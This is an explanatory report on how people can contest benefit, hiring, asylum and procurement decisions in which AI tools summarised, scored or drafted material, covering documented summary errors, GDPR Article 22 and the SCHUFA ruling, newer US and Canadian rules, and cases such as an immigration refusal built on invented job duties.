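# What records people affected by AI-assisted decisions need in order to contest them

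## AI-assisted decisions and what it takes to contest one

An AI-assisted decision is one that a human formally makes after an AI system has summarised, scored, ranked, recommended or drafted something that went into it. For example, a caseworker signs a benefit refusal after reading a machine-written summary of the medical file, or a hiring manager interviews whoever came top of a machine-made ranking. In a solely automated decision, no human has any meaningful part. Several legal systems attach special rights to such decisions, and where they draw the line is a separate legal question. Contesting either kind of decision means asking a body with the power to change it to do so, on stated grounds. The person or firm that the decision is about (the affected party) needs information to do this, and the organisation that made the decision holds most of it.

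### What happens when an official uses a generative model

A generative model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text. The official, or the software around the model, supplies instructions (the prompt) and documents, such as a medical file or a stack of CVs. The model builds its answer one fragment at a time, choosing each from those its training makes likely. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt and documents can produce different answers. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) rebuilt a prompt that the Home Office, the British interior ministry, had refused to publish, and ran it a hundred times to show how the summary changes. Someone who later wants to know what the official saw therefore cannot rely on running the tool again.

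The basic procedure doesn't compare the answer with the documents, so a sentence can read well and still be false. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes such text as fluent, plausible and often indistinguishable from an expert's. It also cites a check of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, which found rates of 1.47% for hallucinations (statements that the source material does not support) and 3.45% for omissions.

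### Four uses, and where errors enter

Summarising a file is the use with the most evidence, nearly all of it from medicine. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, report that evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reviewers found accidental omissions in 18% of 356 AI-drafted notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. They rated only seven omissions and nine hallucinations as dangerous to the patient. Those ratings are less reassuring for benefit claimants, because entitlement can depend on one specific need, and a gap that a doctor would call mild can then decide the claim.

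Doctors also leave things out of records. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records* reports an average of 0.68 omissions per record for physicians, 1.45 for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for a DeepSeek model, with no significant difference in fabrications. Newer models have since surpassed both the GPT and DeepSeek models.

A summary can also mention a condition but misstate how serious it is. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a case in which a patient's "moderate" heart-valve narrowing became "severe". The study closest to a benefits decision is Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took 617 real descriptions of older people's care needs from a London council, made a copy of each with the person's sex switched, and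 had four models summarise both versions. In one pair, Google's Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but wrote "health complications" for the otherwise identical woman. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities for one, so the differences came mainly from omission. The study shows that a summary can understate a need without saying anything false. It doesn't establish that AI summaries in general do this, because Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference between the sexes and both models date from 2024.

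Errors enter the scoring or ranking of people and bids through both the data and the criteria. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a bank's system rejecting a mortgage applicant because her recorded debts are out of date or because someone entered the wrong formula. They also discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. The data in his case may have been accurate, but the complaint was that the test had no proper bearing on the job. In a ranking, an error in a rival's score can also push a correctly scored applicant down the list.

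A recommendation ("refuse", "invite", "award") can inherit any of these errors, and it can also apply the wrong rule or threshold to the right facts. Huang and Grote point out that an official may then misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one. Because this complicates the analysis, they limit theirs to fully automated decisions. A person contesting an AI-assisted decision cannot set aside the official's role in this way.

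Drafting the reasons is the last step in the process, and its errors are the hardest for outsiders to detect. The draft may include a ground the official never considered, or overstate a weak one. If the official signs it anyway, even a well-written letter is poor evidence of how the decision was made.

Some tools fit none of the four uses. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) used historical unemployment claims in Colorado to test a tool that suggested follow-up topics and drafted questions for the claimant and the former employer. If such a tool left out a question and nobody else asked it, the missing fact would never reach the file.

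### A constructed case: the dropped sentence

Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit. Her medical file runs to 40 pages, and the caseworker has an AI tool summarise it. In one sentence of the file, a specialist writes that, because of her seizures, she needs someone to supervise her when she cooks. The summary omits that sentence but is otherwise correct. The caseworker refuses the claim and sends a clear, courteous letter that does not mention AI and explains that the medical evidence does not indicate a need for supervision.

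The case is invented, but British asylum work has a similar one. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. In the pilot, specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries didn't cite the passages they drew on, so a decision-maker who doubted a line had to search the transcript for its source.

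The official answer is that a human reader would catch the gap. In an April 2026 reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister states that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes the tool saved per case in the pilot came from time spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that review. The pilot found similar decision quality with and without the tool, but its decision-makers worked from summaries that specialists had already screened. The finding is therefore a weak guide to live use, where almost no summaries are screened this way.

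### The five steps of a challenge

To get the refusal changed because of the tool's error, the claimant has to do five things:

1. learn that AI was used, and for what;
2. find an error in what the tool produced or in what went into it;
3. show that the error affected the outcome, which lawyers discuss under the name of materiality: whether the outcome could have been different without the error;
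4. prove all this with evidence that a reviewer will accept;
5. reach a body that can change the decision.

A health-care case shows how much the first two steps can depend on luck. Fortune (2025) reported that a healthy man in his twenties received an appointment letter meant for a diabetic and took it for a clerical error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse queried the diagnosis, and the two of them found AI-generated summaries in his notes. He then requested his full records and traced the diagnosis to an entry marked as the work of a tool called Annie AI. He had an easier task than the benefits claimant because the entry was labelled and the error was an addition, which he could recognise as false on sight. In the claimant's case the error is a dropped sentence, which the claimant can find only by comparing the file with the summary, or with a letter that repeats the summary's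 mistake.

For the third step, she has to connect the sentence to the rules of the benefit. If the rules award nothing for supervision while cooking, the error doesn't affect the decision. The fourth step often depends on documents that the other side holds. Under American constitutional law, when a decision rests on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it to be untrue. Bellovin's *Contestability* traces this principle through *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 Supreme Court case on ending welfare payments. Its example of a bad record is *Barry v. Lyon*, in which Michigan refused people food and welfare assistance because a database, with no AI in it, wrongly listed them as fleeing felons. The principle applies less clearly to an omission, since the summary may contain nothing untrue.

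The fifth step, a right to a second look, does little good if the second reader has the same summary as the first. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to the information required for a meaningful second look, including material about the system where the reasoning in an individual case depends on it.

Contesting a decision differs from what the technical literature calls recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Recourse assumes the decision was correct. A letter inviting the claimant to apply again with fresh medical evidence would be recourse, and she would have to obtain a fact that was already in her file.

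### Enough to start a review, enough to win one

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how much a person must know to contest an AI-assisted decision. Information meets the triggering standard if it is enough to have the decision reviewed or investigated, and the overturn standard if it is enough to have it set aside. They require only a serious possibility of error for the triggering standard.

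The claimant needs much less to trigger a review than to have the refusal set aside, because a review hands the investigation to someone with better access. To trigger one, she needs only the refusal letter, which denies any need for supervision, and her own copy of the medical file, which records one. She does not have to know that a tool was involved, so in a case like hers the first of the five steps can wait. To have the refusal set aside, she must also show that the need satisfies the benefit's rules. If the reviewing body asks only whether the caseworker decided properly, she may also have to show that the caseworker never took the sentence recording that need into account. For that she needs the summary and some trace of what the caseworker read. She does not need either if the body decides the claim afresh, because it can read the file itself.

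Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, draw a similar distinction from the technical side. Standard explanations of a model's output, such as a statement that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher, can show that the model goes wrong somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's, but not that it went wrong in the applicant's own case. They argue that three other kinds of evidence are more useful and should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse the decision: wrong information about the person; neglected evidence that would overrule the result; and conflicting predictions about the person from several equally well-supported models. Their argument concerns models that predict an outcome from recorded features, so it applies to written summaries only by analogy.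 The dropped sentence would then count as neglected overruling evidence, which they rank as the strongest ground.

General statistics fall well short of this. If a tool produces faulty summaries 9% of the time, the claimant's summary might be faulty, but so might the summary of anyone else whose file went through it. Without something specific to her case, the statistic would probably not meet even the triggering standard.

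### Who contests, and before whom

In benefits decisions, the affected party is usually the claimant. Someone claiming Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, can contest a decision first through mandatory reconsideration, in which the department reviews its own decision, and then by appealing to a tribunal, which considers the claim afresh. The department is testing a change in how it decides these claims and, according to a minister's reply in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), has not yet assessed the effect on either route. Magesh and colleagues describe American unemployment insurance, where the former employer also has a stake and either side can appeal to a hearing before an administrative law judge.

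A rejected job applicant or a dismissed worker starts with the employer. Private employers rarely owe an applicant any appeal, and the outside routes (a court, an employment tribunal, an equality or data protection authority) generally require a particular legal ground such as discrimination. A losing bidder complains first to the public body that ran the competition, then to a review body or court. In US federal contracting, those are the Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress that hears bid protests, and the Court of Federal Claims. Bidders tend to have lawyers and to know their own bids in detail, but they lack access to competing bids.

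### Why an organisation's own audit records may not help

Organisations that use these tools keep records of how well they work. Huang and Grote explain that such records can be of no help to an individual, because the information that justifies using a system across a whole population differs from information about one decision. The case for using a system rests on its overall track record. Experts test and audit the system, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done so to a proper standard, but a claimant cannot learn from that assurance what happened in her own case. The organisation's interests also differ from hers, since by helping her find its error it may help establish its own liability.

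The Home Office gave its AI summary tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Specialists have since checked 203 summaries and failed 45, as Illingworth found from freedom of information replies. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, puts the share of summaries checked between April and July at 0.3%, based on an estimate of the total. Nearly every claimant therefore has no audit record of their own summary. Specialists fail a summary if it doesn't help the reader get oriented in the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a poor score there cannot fail it. The summary in the constructed benefits case could therefore pass, because everything in it is accurate and it is useful as an overview.

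Automated checking does not solve this problem by itself. The standard method has a second model read the source and the summary and flag problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on clinical notes, including 298 with a known fact removed, and found that they verify what is present but not what is absent. Purpose-built methods do better. Fox and colleagues' own pipeline names the missing fact with 2.7% false alarms, and Lin and colleagues' detector takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents a summary. An organisation could afford to run a similar tool on every file and keep the output with the case, though both methods were built for medical text and would need testing on anything else.

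The person a file describes is best placed to notice that a fact is missing. Asylum claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the AI summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that AI has been used. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

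## When the law treats an AI-assisted decision as automated

Many of the rights to see or challenge a machine's part in a decision apply only if the law counts the decision as automated. A caseworker's or recruiter's signature can be enough to take it out of that category. Countries differ on how much the human must do before a decision no longer counts as automated, and several changed their rules in 2025 and 2026.

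### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit or a job would normally be significant enough. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It must then offer safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also give people the right to know that automated decision-making is taking place and to receive meaningful information about its logic.

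Article 22 depends on the word "solely". *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word as a long-standing concern. On a literal reading, an organisation could escape Article 22 by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. In their view, the human's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

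### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. According to the *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

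Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, so the argument was about whether a score could be a decision. The Court held that it could, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

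The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's action counted as a decision, the woman could be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to her, and the bank could not do so because it generally doesn't have the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. Someone who wants to rely on the ruling against a different organisation has to establish the same kind of fact about that organisation, which requires knowing how often a bad output leads to a bad outcome across many cases.

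It is also unclear how far the ruling reaches beyond credit scores. When a benefits department runs its own tool, it holds both the output and the decision, so the argument about the gap between two organisations largely no longer applies. The other argument still applies, because an output can settle the result in practice no matter who produced it. But the ruling is harder to apply to a written summary than to a score. One can count how many applicants with low scores were refused, but a summary allows no such count unless it ends in a recommendation. A summary that only condenses a medical file may not amount to profiling, which the GDPR defines as using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person.

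### Uber and Ola: when the human doesn't count

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivations of driver accounts as automated decisions. Uber's systems had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud. Uber argued that members of a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge or what they had contributed, and nobody had heard the drivers in person.

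A parallel ruling against Ola, another ride-hailing company, concerned pay and access to data rather than deactivation. The court treated the deductions that Ola's system made from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

The borrower in SCHUFA benefited from a finding about how banks generally behave, while the Uber drivers benefited from the company's failure to show what its reviewers did in their cases. Either kind of evidence can work, which matters because an affected person may be able to get only one.

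Platform workers in the EU should now have less need to argue that an AI-assisted decision was in effect automated. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) describes Article 11 of the directive as a detailed right to human review that includes an explanation. The right covers decisions that an automated system supports as well as those it takes, so workers don't have to prove that the human reviewer was a figurehead.

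### The tests in force at the end of 2026

| Rules | When they apply | Whose decisions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include a score the decision-maker draws strongly on | Public bodies and private organisations | In force; proposed change not adopted |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | Public bodies and private organisations | In force since February 2026 |
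| California: privacy regulations | The output replaces human decision-making, with no human involvement as the rules define it | Larger or data-heavy businesses | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Businesses and nonprofits of any size | Takes effect 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The system assists or replaces human judgment | Federal departments | In force; revised June 2025 |

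The EU may yet loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. Governments have resisted the change too. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped it. By April 2026 the member states had moved on to a second compromise text, according to a Council of the EU note. For now, the version of Article 22 that the Court interpreted in SCHUFA remains in force.

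The UK has already made a similar change. The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A stricter rule still covers decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. It would cover the woman in the constructed benefits case only if she could first show that the caseworker's involvement wasn't meaningful.

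Under **California's** rules, automated decision-making technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Involvement counts only if a human knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business therefore can't avoid the rules merely by naming a reviewer. The rules don't cover public benefits, and they bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million.

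**Colorado** sets a much lower threshold. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before that act took effect. The new law covers technology whose output is used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person in fields including employment and public benefits. The output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If the outcome is adverse, the person is entitled to a description of the technology's role within 30 days and may ask for a human review to the extent commercially reasonable.

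People outside an organisation may not be able to tell whether an AI output affected a decision. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November that address this with a presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text, which presumes material influence if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager interviews the candidates, reads their work samples and also sees an AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review.

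Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the earlier October draft confused correlation with causation. That draft presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if its output was consistent with the outcome, but a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is logically sound, but a rebuttable presumption only determines who must produce evidence about whether the tool caused the result, and the employer has that evidence. Under the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, the presumption applies if the employer saw the output, whether or not the outcome matched it, and a decision that departed from the output now counts in the employer's favour.

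Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it to demand the employer's rebuttal evidence. A court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI.

**Canada** goes furthest in principle. Its federal directive defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". A department must assess a system's impact before using it to help with an administrative decision, and higher-impact systems require stricter safeguards. At the two highest impact levels, a human must make the final decision. But the directive is a government policy, not a statute, and it doesn't bind provinces or private employers.

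### What the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which it classifies mainly by their use. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) compares Article 86 of the Act with the GDPR. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. That wording allows for a human role as well.

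The list in Annex III of the Act includes systems for recruiting and selecting people, such as tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and systems for decisions on promotion and dismissal. It also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and systems that help authorities examine asylum and visa applications. It does not include systems for evaluating bids for public contracts.

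A listed use doesn't always make a system high-risk. The provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing the outcome. For example, the system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people don't qualify. A firm selling a tool that ranks applicants will therefore struggle to claim the exemption, while a firm selling a tool that summarises medical files for benefits officers has an argument for it. The provider makes the initial assessment, and the claimant has no part in it.

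People cannot yet rely on any of the high-risk duties. These were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU has been postponing them through a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. Digital Policy Alert records that a provisional agreement on fixed dates was reached on 7 May 2026 and that the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the Council had committed to approving the agreed text if Parliament adopted it. The new date for recruitment, benefits and the other listed uses is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk, so it is hard to see how a person could use it before the classification rules apply.

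### Why a bidding company is outside most of these rules

Data protection rights belong to natural persons (human beings), so a company whose bid lost because of an automated score has no rights under Article 22, even if no official read any of the bid. Colorado's law likewise protects individuals. A sole trader who bids in their own name may have data protection rights. An engineer whose CV is part of a company's bid may also have them, but only over the engineer's own data, not the company's score.

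The company must therefore rely on procurement law, which requires public buyers to follow their published criteria and usually to tell losing bidders something about why they lost. In one respect the company is better off than a benefits claimant, because its rights to reasons and to challenge the award don't depend on how much of the evaluation a human did. It never has to prove that the human's role was nominal. But procurement law developed around human evaluators, and a buyer can meet the ordinary duty to give reasons without mentioning that a machine produced the scores.

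### Three hard cases

Suppose the caseworker who refused the disability benefit read only an AI summary of the medical file. She weighed what the summary contained and could have decided either way, so it is difficult to call the decision solely automated under Article 22, even though the AI selected every fact she considered. In their guidelines, the European data protection authorities expect a human reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which gives the claimant some help. The claimant could make the same argument under the British test. Canada's definition would cover the tool without any argument about the caseworker's role, because the tool assisted her judgment.

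Colorado's law is generally broader than California's, but California's seems more likely to cover a decision based on an AI summary. California's test requires the human to review other relevant information along with the output. An employer's decision-maker who reads only the summary seems to fail that requirement, so the decision would count as automated. Colorado's law excludes tools that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. It would therefore not cover the omission of the sentence about seizures, however much that sentence mattered. The claimant's best reply would be that the tool did more than summarise. If the summary concluded that the evidence showed no need for supervision, that is arguably an inference about her, which would mean the tool was not used "solely" to summarise.

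Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that Colorado's August draft contained two alternative standards, one of which took into account whether the decision-maker had seen the primary evidence or only the tool's output. The attorney general's office chose the other standard in October, and the Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice. The adopted rules still require independent review of other information before an employer can rebut the presumption, but that requirement applies only to tools that the summary exclusion leaves covered by the law.

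Suppose an AI ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The employer can say that a recruiter chose whom to interview from those 20, but no human considered the other 480 applicants. Their rank alone decided their rejections, which therefore look solely automated under every test that uses the idea. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. Choosing how many applications to read is not a judgment about any of the people whose applications went unread, though the employer might argue that a human made the decision by stopping at 20.

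The same process can produce automated decisions for 96% of applicants and AI-assisted decisions for the rest. An applicant who receives the standard rejection email cannot tell which group she was in. She has a strong claim under Article 22 if she came 21st, but may have none if she came 20th, so she most needs to know her rank or where the recruiter stopped reading. Colorado would presume influence for all 500 if the recruiter looked at the ranking. The employer would have no independent review to cite for the 480 below the cut-off. It might try to rely on the cut-off itself, because the October draft accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as a ground for rebuttal. That ground seems better suited to a fixed requirement, such as holding a licence, than to a place in the AI's ranking.

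**A human decides first and AI drafts the reasons.** This meets almost none of the thresholds, because the AI's output came after the decision and could not have affected it. Colorado excludes both drafting tools and the communication of decisions, and the provider of the drafting tool could try to rely on the AI Act's exemption for improving completed human work. This result is sensible if the human really did decide first. However, an official may lean towards refusal, ask for a draft, and become certain only after reading its fluent grounds, in which case the draft influenced the decision. The letter will look the same either way, and only the organisation's own records can show whether the decision or the draft came first. Without those records, the person has to challenge the letter under the ordinary duty to give reasons.

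### The circularity

In each of these cases, the person's rights depend on what happened inside the organisation: whether the officer opened the file, where the recruiter stopped reading, or when the official made up her mind. The evidence that human involvement was weak is in the organisation's records, but the person may have to prove it was weak before they can obtain those records.

Suppose a rejected applicant asks an employer under the GDPR whether it used automated decision-making and, if so, on what logic. The employer believes, sincerely or because it is convenient, that its recruiter was meaningfully involved, so it replies that it makes no solely automated decisions and has no duty to explain the logic. To show that the reply is wrong, the applicant would need to know how long the recruiter spent on her application, what he read and how often he departs from the system's ranking.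 California's rules similarly give people access to the system's output and information about how the business used it, but only where the technology has replaced human decision-making.

Going to court can break the circle, but it can take years. The woman in SCHUFA complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a score could count as a decision, and her case then had to go back to the German court.

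A claimant also has quicker options, though each is partial. The general right of access to personal data under Article 15 applies whether or not a decision was automated. An AI-written summary of a claimant's health is information about her, so she can ask for it without proving anything about the caseworker. The summary may show her that the sentence is missing, but not whether the caseworker read anything else. She can also complain to a data protection authority. The Court held in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can infringe even if nobody invokes it. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance. A rejection that arrives four minutes after a long application proves little about what a human did, but it ought to be enough to meet the triggering standard and have the authority investigate.

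The more complete answer is to make the organisation prove that a human was involved. The Amsterdam court did this in practice when it held Uber's lack of detail against Uber, and Colorado has now written a version of it into its rules. An organisation that keeps no record of what its reviewers did is then likely to lose the argument about human involvement. If the affected party has to prove that the review was empty, the organisation benefits from having no records.

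## Being told that AI was used

Notice means being told that AI was or will be used in a decision, and for what purpose. The disability claimant with the dropped sentence could trigger a review without notice by comparing her refusal letter with her medical file. Notice matters more to people who can't make that comparison, and to anyone who later needs the AI output as evidence, because people rarely ask for a document they don't know exists.

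### Three kinds of notice

General publication means disclosing to the public that an organisation uses a tool, usually through a register, an inventory or an impact assessment. Lawyers and journalists can then find out which tools exist, and an affected party can name one in a request for records. But general publication doesn't show whether the tool was used in a particular decision. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes the result for people refused Canadian visas. The immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), points to its public AI register and its impact assessments as evidence of openness. University of Toronto researchers compared one of those assessments, for a system that sorts visa applications, with thousands of posts on Reddit's Canadian immigration forums. They found applicants using other people's bank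 balances and waiting times to try to work out what had happened to their files. Immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role.

A warning before use reaches the people in a particular process while they can still act on it. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* discusses one from US Special Operations Command, which told bidders that it "may employ AI as a tool" to summarise proposals, check that they met the requirements and highlight possible strengths and weaknesses. A bidder who reads this can write a proposal that software is less likely to misread, ask how the tool works, or object. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) generally accepts protests about the terms of a competition only until bids are due, so a bidder who waits to see whether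 it wins may lose the right to complain about a use of AI that the buyer announced. The bidder also can't tell from "may" whether anyone ran the tool on its proposal. The same document described the tool as saving none of its reports, so there might be no output to request afterwards.

Only a statement in the decision letter links the use of AI to a particular outcome. People read it when they are deciding whether to challenge the decision, and learn from it that there was an AI output worth asking for. The statement is more helpful if it describes precisely what the tool did.

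### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In late February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. IRCC said her job duties didn't match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. The duties listed in its letter included "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that Adé had never done such work or described it in her application.

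IRCC stated in a disclaimer at the bottom of the letter that it had used generative AI to help process her application. The *Toronto Star*, which broke the story on 24 March, reported that this was believed to be the first such disclosure in an immigration refusal. According to the *Star*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the disclaimer also said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that generative AI "was not used to make or recommend a decision".

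Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file. The fullest retelling of the *Star*'s report, Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), ends with the reopening, as does Powell's column of 7 April. (The Gazette's headline gets Adé's nationality wrong.) New Canadian Media's later article also refers to the case, but none of the three mentions a new decision or a court ruling.

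Adé didn't need the disclaimer to find the error. The false duties were in the reasons, she knew what her job was, and her application showed what she had submitted. The letter also showed that the error mattered, because it gave the mismatch in duties as the ground for refusal. She could have asked for reconsideration on the same evidence even if IRCC had never mentioned AI.

The disclaimer did give her a possible cause, and so something specific to ask for. Vukelic told the *Star* that he "would love to see what the officer saw". The disclaimer also let outsiders check the department's public statements. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note for ministers, rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". Adé's letter disclosed its use in support of processing an application. The two statements are compatible only if working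 out an applicant's occupation counts as processing rather than supporting a decision, even when the refusal depends on that occupation.

The disclaimer didn't show where the duties came from. Vukelic believes the AI hallucinated them, and it may have. But they read like a real job description, so a person or a piece of software may instead have mixed in material from someone else's file. Settling this would require the documents given to the tool and the text it produced.

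If the tool had instead left out one of Adé's real duties, and the letter had said only that her evidence didn't show enough relevant experience, nothing in the reasons would have looked false. The disclaimer would have been her only clue that a machine-written account of her job might exist. But it didn't specify what the AI had generated, and the assurance that an officer had checked everything might have persuaded her to drop the matter. Telling her that the department had used an AI tool to summarise her employment letters, and that she could have a copy of the summary, would have been much more useful.

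Proving that AI was used is not enough to win a case. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) reviews Canadian challenges to Chinook, software that IRCC uses to process applications in bulk. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the Federal Court rejected the argument that using Chinook made a refusal unfair. Karas finds that challenges to specific defects in an officer's reasoning have done better in Canada than broad attacks on automation, which have generally failed. The false duties would therefore probably have been a stronger argument for Adé in court than the disclaimer.

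### Salient CRGT: an allegation without notice

Salient CRGT, an American contractor, suspected that AI had evaluated its bid but had received no notice of AI use. It had bid to run cloud services for the government's personnel background-check system, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, was buying. The agency chose a rival, Omni Fed, then re-evaluated both bids after Salient protested, and chose Omni again. Salient received "low confidence", the worst rating, on two of the three technical factors, and Omni received "high confidence" on all three. Salient's price was about $550 million and Omni's about $472 million.

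Salient protested again, and GAO dealt with the AI allegation in a footnote to *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), decided on 5 January. Salient had alleged that the agency relied on AI "rather than agency evaluators", but had not made this a separate ground of protest. The agency's contracting officer replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient had a chance to comment on this reply but didn't address it, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it.

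GAO therefore did not decide whether the agency had used AI, or whether it would have been allowed to. The decision also does not explain Salient's silence. Burr & Forman, a law firm that represents contractors, suggests that Salient lacked the information to back up its claim, which is plausible but is an inference.

Salient framed its allegation as a question of whether AI or humans evaluated the bids, which made it easy to answer. "Humans did" would be a complete and truthful reply even if every evaluator had worked from an AI summary. A better question would have been whether anyone had used an AI tool to summarise, compare or score the bids, or to draft the findings, and if so, where the outputs were. Losing bidders can ask this in the debriefing that agencies often give them.

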